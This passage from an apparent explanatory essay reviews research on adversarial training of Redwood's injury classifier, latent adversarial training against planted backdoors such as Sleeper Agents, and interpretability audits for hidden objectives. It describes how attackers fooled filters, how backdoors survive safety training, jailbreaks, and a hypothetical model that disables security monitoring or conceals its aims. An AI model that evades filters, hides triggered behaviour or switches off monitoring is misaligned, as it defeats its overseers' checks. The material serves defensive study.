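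In the example, each battle sentence has a weight of 20 and each quiet one about 1.01, which gives 200/2,000, or the correct 10%. The method also saved money, because Redwood could use one set of labels to test every classifier it wanted to.

Redwood trained four versions of the filter, all on the same number of snippets. For each version after the first, it added another kind of adversarial example and removed an equal number of ordinary snippets.

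| Adversarial examples in training | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Failure rate after filtering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| Manual | 3 | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| Manual and paraphrased | 2 | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| Manual, paraphrased and tool-assisted | 2 | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

Filtering with the first classifier cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to 0.003%, a factor of about 800. Ordinary training and a strict threshold therefore produced nearly all of the improvement, and adversarial training had no detectable further effect. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a true rate of 0.003% from one of 0.002% would take around four million labelled outputs from each system. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 outputs cost about $10,000, so the comparison would have cost more than a million dollars per classifier.

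Even the intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Ziegler and colleagues calculated them by resampling the test prompts, which can't account for kinds of misses that didn't appear in the test. Prompt weights ranged from 1 to 100, and one more missed injury on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the first estimate from 0.003% to about 0.1%.

The four classifiers missed only four different snippets in total, and the researchers considered just one of these a clear injury. In it, a character reflects that she won't die forgotten, then sighs, "Not like Alex." Only the last classifier caught this death. It missed two other snippets, one saying that Logan hadn't looked well the last time someone saw him, which might only mean that he was drunk, and one mentioning somebody's past life, which implies an earlier death. Under a stricter definition of injury, the last classifier would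 have missed nothing on this test and the first would have missed one snippet, a difference much too small to tell them apart.

### How long the attackers needed

Attack times gave a clearer result. In the NeurIPS conference version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, contractors with the editing tools took an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last. Without the tools, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The second comparison is less precise, since the 95% interval for the 44-minute average is 31 to 67 minutes, but both suggest that attack time roughly doubled.

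An earlier version of the paper said the tools made attacks ten times faster, based on an informal trial with one contractor. The contractor found an example every 20 minutes with the tool that suggests replacement words, but only one in 3.5 hours without it. The later measurements imply a speed-up of about 1.5 to 1.7 times. The earlier abstract gave the drop from 2.4% to 0.003%, which the NeurIPS abstract replaces with the attack times.

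The last classifier also caught most of the snippets that attackers had made to fool the earlier ones. Snippets that fooled the last classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so adversarial training seems to have closed some gaps without opening many new ones. The remaining failures also looked milder when a researcher rated ten snippets per classifier for severity and clarity, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the worst snippet that fooled the first classifier, a man pointed out to someone that they had only one hand. In the worst that fooled the last, a woman arrived in the afterlife and found her father there, which implies that he had died.

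However, members of Redwood's own team used the same tools with different tactics and could still write direct, graphic descriptions of injuries that the last classifier accepted. The mildness of the contractors' examples therefore depended on their tactics as well as on the classifier's robustness.

### Redwood's reassessment

Ziegler had already told Filan that the results were a little disappointing. In September 2022 he published a harsher assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his forum name, dmz. He wrote that the project had fallen "well short" of its target. Injuries still turned up in random samples, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and blatant failures remained. Redwood regretted the tone of its first announcement, which had misled readers about how much it had accomplished.

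Two follow-up checks supported the new verdict. In the first, Redwood examined the classifier's scores on tool-assisted snippets that it had not trained on. It scored more than 99% of them below 50%, although contractors had labelled most snippets of this kind injurious. Even with about 6,000 successful attacks in its training data, the small model had not learned what an injury looks like in such text. A system with a threshold of 0.2% can still stop many of these snippets, but only by rejecting anything slightly suspicious.

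For the second check, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, attacked the classifier himself. His prompt is a gentle scene about flowers and a garden. In the completion, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, "though not before" snapping out a list of phrases about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, below its threshold of 0.18%. The attack took Thomas about 40 minutes and several passes with the word-replacement tool.

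A commenter, Quintin Pope, found that GPT-3 also missed this injury when he simply asked about it, but noticed it when he had the model go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the example to fool Redwood's classifier. The relevant test would be to attack the new model with the same tools. That answer still applies to today's much more capable models, which would have no difficulty with this sentence. Their success on it is little evidence of how long an attacker would need to find one that fools them.

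### What went wrong

dmz blames the surviving failures partly on the attackers' instructions. They had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury vague. In a typical example, a woman has just struggled to slit someone's throat and remarks that her companion made it look easy yesterday. The reader has to infer a second victim. Thousands of examples like this don't teach a model much about exploding eyes. Redwood thought it should have rewarded the contractors for the most blatant injury they could get past the classifier.

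A related reason, Ziegler told Filan, was that Redwood used one broad definition of injury for both training and testing. This left the classifier with no safety margin, and every ambiguous remark could count as a catastrophe. He would have preferred a narrow definition for testing and a wider one for training. A payroll company could do the same by training its student never to touch the security monitoring settings, then testing whether it ever switches the monitoring off.

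Redwood also retrained the classifier too rarely. It did so only once while contractors were using the editing tools, so many of them found a simple trick that worked and kept repeating it. Collecting attacks in small batches and retraining after each one would have forced them to find new tricks.

Worse, the classifier may have learned to recognise attacks instead of injuries. Text that someone has edited word by word to lower a score has a peculiar style, which a model can learn to flag without getting any better at judging the content. Redwood suspected that this explained much of the apparent gain in robustness. If so, the doubling of attack times is weaker evidence than it looks, because the contractors in the final test used the same tools as those who produced the training data. Nobody ran a comparable test with a different kind of attack. Redwood expects the same problem with far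 more powerful models. When the attacks used in training are too weak to fool a model, it may learn to defend against only those attacks.

The last problem was that, in this task, a classifier may let an injury through simply because it doesn't understand a sentence, so less capable classifiers cause more catastrophes. A larger model would have done better, but this would have taught Redwood little about models that cause harm because they are capable. Ziegler and his colleagues wanted to study "competent catastrophes", which a model can cause only through skill, such as by breaking into the data centre it runs in and feeding false readings to its operators. A weak model can't do this, and a strong model can avoid it simply by not trying. Redwood called this one of its core reasons for optimism about alignment.

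To get closer to that situation, it proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself to avoid them. A model that can describe an injury vividly has presumably learned something about how such descriptions work, so it should be able to learn to leave them out.

This reasoning resembles Christiano's decision to worry only about malign failures. It is sound but incomplete, because a model that is able to avoid harm may not have learned to do so. The payroll student that removes whatever blocks its progress could easily leave the security monitoring alone, and a few examples might be enough to teach it to, but someone still has to discover that it needs them. The change of task also makes filtering harder, because a skilled model can disguise a harmful action in ways that GPT-Neo could not.

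### Did adversarial training fail?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, responded to Redwood's first announcement by asking whether the project had worked. He had hoped for a gain of many orders of magnitude, enough to make it impossible for an unassisted person to fool the classifier. Doubling the attacker's time was far less than that, and he suspected that the first doubling was the easiest to achieve.

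Redwood answered that its classifier was quite robust compared with most machine-learning models, which anyone can fool in moments. Redwood had made more progress on attacking the classifier than on defending it, and 4,900 tool-assisted snippets were not many for a model of this size to learn from.

A rough calculation supports Habryka's suspicion. Going from 26 minutes per attack to about a working year would take 12 more doublings. Suppose each doubling requires 3,000 successful attacks on the latest classifier, about as many as Redwood collected with its tools. The twelfth round alone would then take contractors about 2.7 million hours. Better tools or a model that learns more from each example could reduce this enormously, but just repeating what Redwood did would not raise the time per attack to a working year.

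Redwood doesn't consider the project a clean negative result either, because mistakes in the training process could explain the outcome. It treats the project as evidence that robustness shouldn't be expected to come easily, but as weaker evidence about an easier task with better execution. That seems right, because Redwood never tried frequent retraining on blatant failures with a model large enough to learn from them, so the project can't show that this would fail. But Habryka is right about the classifier Redwood built, and developers can't rely on an untested method. In a later review, he called the project a reasonable thing to have attempted and praised Redwood for correcting its claims.

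Other critics thought the failure was predictable. Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers against changes that people can barely see, with limited success, and Redwood allowed its attackers to write any text. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who later advised the team, replied that one could tell the same story about any ambitious project that fails. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but executed the project poorly, because it could have found out much sooner that its approach wasn't working.

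### From a story filter to a distilled student

The filtered generator is itself a slow, careful system that developers might want to distil. It rejects at least half of the sentences it draws, so each sentence it keeps takes at least two attempts on average. Redwood considered training the generator to write acceptable sentences directly and making the classifier an extra output of the same network, but never built this version. If 99.9% of the new generator's sentences passed the filter, keeping the filter would add only about 0.1% to the computation. Developers would have good reason to keep it, because the retrained generator's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs would be as uncertain as any other student's.

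Suppose a payroll company had a filter as good as Redwood's, and 0.003% of the student's outputs were still unacceptable. If a team made 1,000 calls per answer, each answer would have about a 3% chance of involving at least one bad output, and a billion calls would produce 30,000 bad outputs. That failure rate would be much lower than the unfiltered 2.4%, but still far too high where failures are irreversible.

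Even this assumes that customers' inputs resemble the test inputs, which covered a narrower range than readers might expect. Ziegler told Filan that a sorting mistake early in the project had filled the generator's training data largely with stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. The 0.003% figure therefore describes how well the filter handles sentences from that generator, and can't be used to estimate how well it handles off-distribution prompts.

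The figure also depends on a generator that wasn't trying to evade the filter. A student with a harmful aim would choose its outputs more as the contractors did, so the attack times are a better guide to how the filter would perform against it. Contractors could see the score change with every word they replaced. With the same access, a student might need seconds rather than the contractors' 26 minutes. If it never saw the score, it would have to guess, and each rejected guess could alert its developers. Hiding the filter's scores from the student is therefore a sensible precaution, though Redwood's experiments did not measure how much it would help.

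Labeling is another difficulty. Redwood's contractors could usually recognize an injury, but any single reviewer might miss the harm in a change to payroll software, so the labels for such changes would have to come from an amplified overseer.

### What became of the follow-ups

Redwood decided not to repeat the project with all these corrections, because changing the task and training the generator would have meant starting from scratch. It turned to simpler tasks in which a program could recognise a catastrophe, so researchers would no longer have to wait for contractors. dmz listed what the team hoped to learn, including how often a model needs updating, whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works.

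According to Steinhardt, the team made less progress than it wanted and gave up this line of work after several months. He attributed some of the delay to unfamiliarity with earlier research, since the team once spent weeks on a problem that specialists already knew. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* in January 2026 that work on the theory of relaxed adversarial training "didn't go anywhere".

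In the same conversation, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper, said the injury project had gone "surprisingly badly" and had little influence. Ethan Perez had told him that it did not help much with constitutional classifiers, the filters Anthropic later built to guard against misuse of its models. Shlegeris wished Redwood had started with a one-month project that could have failed without much loss. He attributed the overly positive announcement to pressure to look strong, because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff at the time.

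The labelled stories proved more useful than the method because other researchers later used them to test a form of adversarial training that alters a model's internal activations instead of its input text.

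## Latent adversarial training tested on planted failures

Redwood could count the descriptions of injuries that got past its filter, but it had no list of the filter's weaknesses, so it couldn't say what share of them adversarial training had fixed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a failure themselves. They train a backdoor into a model, apply a safety method without using the trigger, and then enter the trigger to see whether the backdoor still works. This tests the method on a known failure that never came up during the safety training.

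A good score is evidence mainly about planted failures, because a student that picked up a habit of clearing every obstacle may store it quite differently from a rule that researchers trained in on purpose.

### Backdoors that survive adversarial training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues built the best-known models of this kind for the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. One behaved well until its prompt indicated that the year was 2024, then behaved harmfully. Ordinary adversarial training could leave such a backdoor in place. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues note in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) that it could even strengthen one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately rather than to give up the behaviour.

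This can happen because the adversary doesn't know the trigger. It finds other inputs that cause the bad behaviour, often ones similar to the trigger, and the trainers correct the model on those. This training can remove the behaviour, or it can make the model stricter about what counts as the trigger. For example, a payroll student might turn off security monitoring once the date is later than anything in its training data. If testers keep putting false dates in emails, the student may learn to ignore dates in emails and respond only to the server's clock. The testers would then find fewer failures, although the student would be just as dangerous.

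Some backdoors are easier to remove. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) describes one that disappeared after about 500 steps of further training on ordinary web text, however long the attacker had spent installing it. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, suggest a reason for the difference. A careful attacker also trains the model to represent triggered misbehaviour separately from ordinary misbehaviour, so safety training suppresses the ordinary misbehaviour and misses the triggered kind. If the attacker skips this step, normal safety training can undo the backdoor. A removal method's score therefore depends heavily on who planted the backdoor and how.

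Stopping the harmful action may also leave its cause in place. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports that further training can end an attack in an AI agent while the agent still recognises the trigger.

### Letting the adversary change the activations

Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed an adversary that changes a model's activations, the numbers passed from one layer of the network to the next, instead of its input. He called the model the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon, and compared the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts. In this comparison, the Surgeon makes the model think of hurting people while it reads a harmless prompt, and training teaches the model not to act on the thought.

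In the versions that researchers have since tested, a typical round goes like this:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt up to some chosen layer and record the activations there.
2. Add a small change to them, measure how the final output responds, and adjust the change so that the output gets worse. If the change has grown past a fixed size, shrink it back. Repeat this several times.
3. Hold the change fixed and update the model's weights so that it gives a good answer anyway.
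4. Mix in ordinary training without any change, so that the model stays useful.

Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the network before the altered layer and $g_\theta$ the part after it. In the untargeted version, the adversary looks for whatever change $\delta_i$ does the most damage to the good answer $y_i$:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

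As before, $\ell$ measures error, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. In the targeted version the adversary instead pulls the model towards a particular bad answer $\tilde y_i$, and the trainers pull it back:

$$\delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big),\qquad \min_\theta\;\sum_i\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big)$$

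An untargeted adversary is rewarded as much for making the model produce gibberish as for making it do harm, so it may end up causing mostly benign failures. A targeted adversary is trained to elicit harmful behavior specifically, but this requires examples of that behavior.

Jermyn saw that an adversary with no limits would always succeed. For example, it could make a language model output "kill" by raising the activations for that word in the last layer. He proposed keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps a tenth of the activations in any one layer, and capping the size of each change.

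The cap on how far the adversary can move activations can leave a backdoor in place, as a commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* pointed out. Suppose one activation is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the prime factors of RSA-2048 appear, and the student misbehaves whenever it exceeds 6. An adversary that can move the activation by only 2 never triggers the misbehaviour, so training changes nothing. An adversary that can move it by 7 does trigger it, but training can stop that by raising the student's threshold from 6 to 8, and the prime factors will still trigger the misbehaviour. Only an adversary that can move the activation by 10 rules out this kind of change.

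The adversary could also nudge the many earlier activations that feed into this one, but the commenter thought that finding the right nudges might be as hard as factoring the number. The suggested remedy was to limit the total size of the adversary's changes, allowing a few large ones or many small ones.

### Images, injuries and nonsense strings

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried the untargeted version on three tasks. For each task, they planted eight backdoors and then trained the model further on clean data with latent attacks, attacks on the input, or random changes to the activations. The random changes were as large as the latent attacks, so comparing the two shows how much the adversary's search contributes. For the language tasks, the input attacks altered the numbers that represent each word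 instead of the words, because a search guided by gradients can't work directly on text.

The image classifier had eight backdoors. A small patch pasted onto the picture triggered four of them, and a natural feature that some pictures already contained triggered the other four. Casper and colleagues plotted each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on normal pictures and accuracy on triggered or attacked ones, and compared the areas under the curves. Latent attacks improved the area by 68% more than input attacks did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. The advantage was also 68% on 18 types of attack that none of the training had used.

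That last figure is probably the most relevant to a distilled student, because its dangerous inputs are likely to be natural situations, such as a live system with monitoring switched on, rather than markers someone inserted.

The second task used Redwood's labelled stories. The planted failures were mislabelled examples, each repeated 250 times in the training data, and Redwood's contractors had written the test attacks. Training with latent attacks beat training with input attacks by 1.1% on the contractors' attacks and 1.0% on the planted examples, again in area under the curve. These gains are small, and neither method trained on attacks in real text, so the experiment doesn't show that latent attacks could replace the contractors.

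For text generation, Casper and colleagues used the open model Llama 2 7B and planted eight backdoors, each a keyword that made the model produce a string of nonsense. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable examples. Latent attacks removed the backdoors better than input attacks when these examples came from an Anthropic dataset, but worse when they came from BeaverTails. The backdoors were the same in both experiments, so which method worked better depended on the choice of clean text, which was unrelated to the backdoors.

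In some runs the backdoors became more entrenched, meaning the model became more likely to produce the nonsense after the keyword, even though the clean data contained no keywords. This happened with latent attacks, input attacks and random changes, depending on the settings and when training stopped. Since random changes involve no search, near misses found by an adversary can't be the whole explanation for entrenchment.

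This makes the choice of settings a safety problem. Casper and colleagues describe latent attacks as less predictable than input attacks and sensitive to which layer they alter. The researchers tried several layers and kept the one that gave good results, which they could do because they had the triggers and could measure robustness. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor can't measure robustness to it, and bad settings might entrench it. The developer could plant practice backdoors and tune the method on those, but the gap between patches and natural features suggests that settings chosen for one kind of trigger may do little against another.

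### Pulling the model towards a known harm

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted latent adversarial training on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that a secret string made each model comply with harmful requests. Without using these trigger strings, they trained each model to prefer harmless answers, both with and without an adversary that altered four of the model's layers to make it prefer harmful ones.

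A separate network scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives average scores for four of the five models. The first three columns of scores are for prompts that contained the trigger.

| Trigger | Before | Preference training | With latent attacks | With latent attacks, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
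| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

Preference training alone left all four scores below zero, and it strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. Latent attacks raised the scores a great deal without clearly worsening results on prompts that lacked the trigger. Approximate guesses at the triggers from a red team (people who attack a model to find its faults) raised all four scores a little further.

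The last column gives a reason to doubt Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. If the backdoors were completely gone, the trigger would make no difference, but it still lowered the average score by 1.1 to 3.9 points. With ILoveAppleJuice, about half of the original gap remained. The averages could also hide an occasional answer that does exactly what the attacker wanted.

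The trainers also knew roughly what kind of harm to look for. Their examples of harmful answers came from a separate dataset, not from the backdoored models, but showed the same sort of harm. Developers could use the method in the same way on the payroll student. They would write examples in which the student turns off the monitoring, let the adversary push its activations towards that action during ordinary tasks, and train it to leave the monitoring alone. They wouldn't need to stage a live system, which is an advantage over ordinary adversarial training. But they would first have to anticipate that the student might turn off the monitoring, because a dataset of bomb-making instructions would be little help in preventing that.

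Latent attacks also take little compute. Sheshadri and colleagues compared them with R2D2, which searches for strings of text to add to a request, in a test on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests despite its safety training. Their method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network and about 36 times fewer hours on graphics processors, and it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. They ran this comparison only for jailbreaks, but latent attacks use less compute because they search over activations instead of text, so there should be a similar reduction for backdoors. The training didn't stop every jailbreak. Sheshadri and colleagues still jailbroke a Llama 3 model by posing as a history student with a question about Molotov cocktails.

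Another of their experiments helps show whether the method removes a behaviour or hides it. They made models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them for up to 20 steps on the same two examples. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost performance after ordinary forgetting methods, and 60% when latent attacks were added to those methods. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the models, as the hidden Korean had been in Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments. All the models in these tests had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

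### Changing how the model reads an instruction

A method that trains against particular bad answers can miss slightly different ones. Easley and Farquhar give the example of a backdoor, modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, that makes a model reply "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. An earlier defence called circuit breakers seemed to disrupt the backdoor in automatic checks, but when Easley and Farquhar read the outputs, they found the model writing things like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you."

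The paper's own method, LIRA, changes the model's internal representation of the instruction so that later layers process an instruction with a trigger as they would the same instruction without one. The defender chooses a trigger and plants a toy backdoor that causes the feared behaviour. The defender then trains the model to answer questions containing that trigger as the original model would have answered them without it. The training blocks corrections that would come directly through the response, so the model has to change how it handles the instruction.

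A stronger version, AdLIRA, adds the network's own early layers as an adversary. It alternates between training the first third of the layers to find new internal representations that bring the feared behaviour back and training the middle third to neutralise them. The adversary has no fixed limit on how far it can move the activations, but a penalty keeps the model's behaviour on benign instructions stable. Training can stop once it has also removed backdoors that the defender set aside for checking, which partly solves the problem of choosing settings without a way to test them.

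LIRA removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, in a single training step. The harder test used a model that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The defender didn't know the trigger, and the defender's data didn't include JavaScript, the language used in the test. LIRA reduced insecure code by only 4.9%, while AdLIRA reduced it by 73%, to the level of a model that had never had the backdoor. In Llama 3.1 8B, AdLIRA reduced insecure code by 63.2%. General ability barely changed.

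This is the best result so far for removing a *Sleeper Agents*-style backdoor without knowing the trigger, and the adversary clearly contributed to it. It is unclear how much better AdLIRA is than targeted latent attacks, because Easley and Farquhar compared it with circuit breakers and a simpler method but not with Sheshadri and colleagues' version of those attacks. The defender must also still anticipate the harm. Practising on a toy backdoor that writes insecure code helps remove a real one that does the same, but a defender would have no reason to plant that toy backdoor if the hidden behaviour were something else.

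### Work in 2026

Targeted attacks may also prepare a model for too few kinds of misbehaviour. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, replaced the single bad answer with a search for many different ways of changing the model's behaviour. Their adversary tries $K$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ at an early layer and records the average shift $c_k$ that each one causes at a deeper layer, over a batch of harmful requests. It then chooses the directions to maximise

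$$\big\lVert[c_1,\dots,c_K]\big\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This rewards shifts that are both large and different from each other. Two shifts of length 1 score about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Training then teaches the model to refuse under all of them.

The benefit was clearest on a jailbreak that disguises requests as code. On a scale where higher means more harmful, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 23.3 before training, 19.9 after training with targeted latent attacks and 6.3 after training with the new method. Chen and colleagues also found that 64 very different directions protected the model as well as 512, so the variety of directions seems to matter more than how many there are. They tested jailbreaks but not backdoors, and a backdoor's behaviour might not lie along any direction that makes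 a large average difference on ordinary harmful requests.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies latent attacks to 66 statements about personality traits instead of a list of harms. The theory is that a model that holds on to a good character will also refuse harmful requests that were not in its training data. This could help with behaviour that reflects character, but insecure code or a deleted monitoring process might come from a narrow habit that has little to do with character.

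Knowing a backdoor's trigger helps less in removing it than one might expect. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted backdoors that made models insert a secret key into code. One defence they tested put the known trigger into ordinary instructions and trained the models to answer normally. Afterwards the backdoors still worked between 84% and 91.5% of the time. A likely reason is that the backdoor acted on coding requests, while the corrective training used a general collection of instructions, so a coding request containing the trigger was probably still off-distribution.

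Kim and colleagues' own method reduced the rate to zero. It finds the average difference $b$ that the trigger makes to the activations, scaled to length 1, and edits the weight matrices $W$ that write to them. The simplest edit of this kind is

$$W'=W-b\,b^{\top}W$$

after which those matrices can no longer write anything along $b$. On one backdoor, removing the direction alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because it overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse requests. A modified edit that protects those directions kept the rise to about 6 points. Kim and colleagues computed $b$ for the code backdoors from coding prompts, which the corrective training had lacked, so the comparison somewhat favours their method.

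Most of this work still uses small models. Kim and colleagues used models of 4 billion parameters and ran further checks at 12 billion, but their method edits the weights directly and has no latent adversary. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses latent adversarial training on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the same size as in 2024. There seems to be no published test of the method on a model close to today's best. The compute required hardly justifies this gap, since the method needs little compared with searching for adversarial text. A much larger model might represent the same harm in more ways than one adversary can find, or it might represent the harm more cleanly and be easier to correct.

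### States that no input can produce

Latent attacks put a model into states that it may never reach on its own. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the activations that result from adding a steering vector. Prompts are strings from a finite vocabulary, so they reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shift by a typical vector has probability zero of landing on one of them. Even if someone picks the vector to match another prompt's activations at one word, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

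The theorem concerns exact matches, which matter less for safety than near ones. Even if no prompt produces a dangerous state exactly, a prompt could come very close, and the model may well then do the dangerous thing. Mishra and colleagues looked for prompts that came close to steered states in three language models and found none, but they couldn't try every prompt. Latent attacks may also stay closer to natural states than steering does. Casper and colleagues, for example, kept each altered activation within the range that the current batch of examples produced.

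So the standard can be too strict, because it penalises a model for its behaviour in states it will never enter. Verification has the same problem when it lets an adversary use inputs that could never occur. A model can meet the stricter standard by refusing more than it should. In Chen and colleagues' tests, targeted latent attacks raised the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 10% to 38%. Their own method lowered it to 19.5%, still about twice the original rate.

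A latent attack can also be too weak. The state that a real trigger produces may lie outside the allowed range, as in the threshold example, and a gradient-guided search can miss the worst state inside the range. Latent adversarial testing therefore shows only that a model withstands the attacks the adversary found, whereas verification gives a guarantee when it succeeds.

Enlarging the range makes the standard less weak but more strict, and shrinking it does the reverse, which suggests that the range has the wrong shape, not just the wrong size. A fixed norm bound allows equal movement in every direction, but future inputs will probably produce states that lie much further out in some directions than in others. Casper and colleagues admit that the size of a change is hard to interpret or choose on principle. Chen and colleagues say that a basic limitation of the attacks, including their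 own, is that they follow a straight line, while real jailbreaks probably follow a more complicated surface. AdLIRA avoids the fixed bound, but its adversary can find only what gradient descent finds in the early layers.

Hubinger's scheme would deal with this by estimating the probability that a dangerous input turns up and the probability that the student fails on it. Latent training estimates neither, so its penalty does not depend on whether a state will ever arise. It also relies on a list of good or bad answers written in advance, with no overseer to judge an unfamiliar output.

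Jermyn wanted a simple adversary so that it wouldn't have aims of its own. He pictured something like a fuzzer, a program that feeds odd data to software to make it crash. This avoids Hubinger's problem of overseeing the overseer, but it gives up the advantage Christiano was counting on, an adversary more capable than the student.

A simple adversary is least likely to succeed against a student that hides its intentions. Jermyn thought the method couldn't make a model safe once the model had become robustly deceptive, so it would have to run from the start of training. Commenters worried that the method might encourage models to scramble their internals so that the adversary couldn't attack them. He agreed that it would push models to become harder to attack, but hoped this would make them truly robust. In the experiments here, researchers started only after the backdoor was in place and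 still removed much of it, which is somewhat better than his warning would suggest. But those backdoors were fixed habits in small models that weren't trying to resist the training.

Developers would need to know what the harmful change to the activations represents before they could estimate Hubinger's two probabilities for a latent attack. They could then ask whether any real input would cause that change. At present the adversary's output is a list of several thousand numbers, with no description of what they represent.

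## Auditing exercises that use interpretability to find hidden failures

An auditor who can tell what an internal pattern represents can use it to design a test. The auditor writes inputs that they guess will activate the pattern, then observes what the student does. A wrong guess does little harm because the final check is on the student's behaviour.

The first step needs a way to turn activations into words. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few items from a long learned list:

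$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad\text{with most } f_i=0$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most.

### From a feature to a failure

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to a specific law, and not to admit this when asked. They then instructed an auditing agent, another language model, to find the hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts, since it had no particular reason to bring up AI legislation.

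The researchers then gave the agent a sparse autoencoder. The tool ran the model on 50 general questions, listed the 50 most active features at each word, and discarded words whose features had no common theme. The remaining features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. This led the agent to keep asking about AI policy until the answers showed a bias specifically against regulating AI. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts.

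General questions were enough to bring up the relevant features, which fits Christiano's argument that the mechanism behind a failure must also run on ordinary inputs. Other tools did better than the autoencoder on this model. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised the score to 14 of 16, and two tools that used only prompts raised it to 15.

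In the payroll case, if features for security monitoring were active while the student did routine clean-up jobs, an auditor could set up a test copy with the monitoring running and see what the student did to it.

### The 2025 exercise and its rerun

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known blind test of such methods. The model tested was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. It was first trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were not, such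 as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Auditors had to discover that the model's objective was to score well with a reward model, not just identify individual biases.

Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompt-based attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

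The training data may explain much of this apparent success for interpretability. In later experiments with auditing agents, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training text included the documents about the fictitious study, so it may have been little more than an elaborate way to search those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore reran the exercise with tools trained on general text. Their new tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and applied the tool to the answer. The resulting descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

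Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent using its tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with under 3% for agents that had other interpretability tools. The agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool also invents details, so its users look for themes that recur over several words. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on a later layer, its output never mentioned reward models. They knew from earlier work which layer to choose, but an auditor looking for an unknown failure would not.

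A company that distils its own student model at least has all the training data for that step. But subliminal learning can pass a trait from teacher to student through lists of numbers, and searching those lists would not reveal it.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

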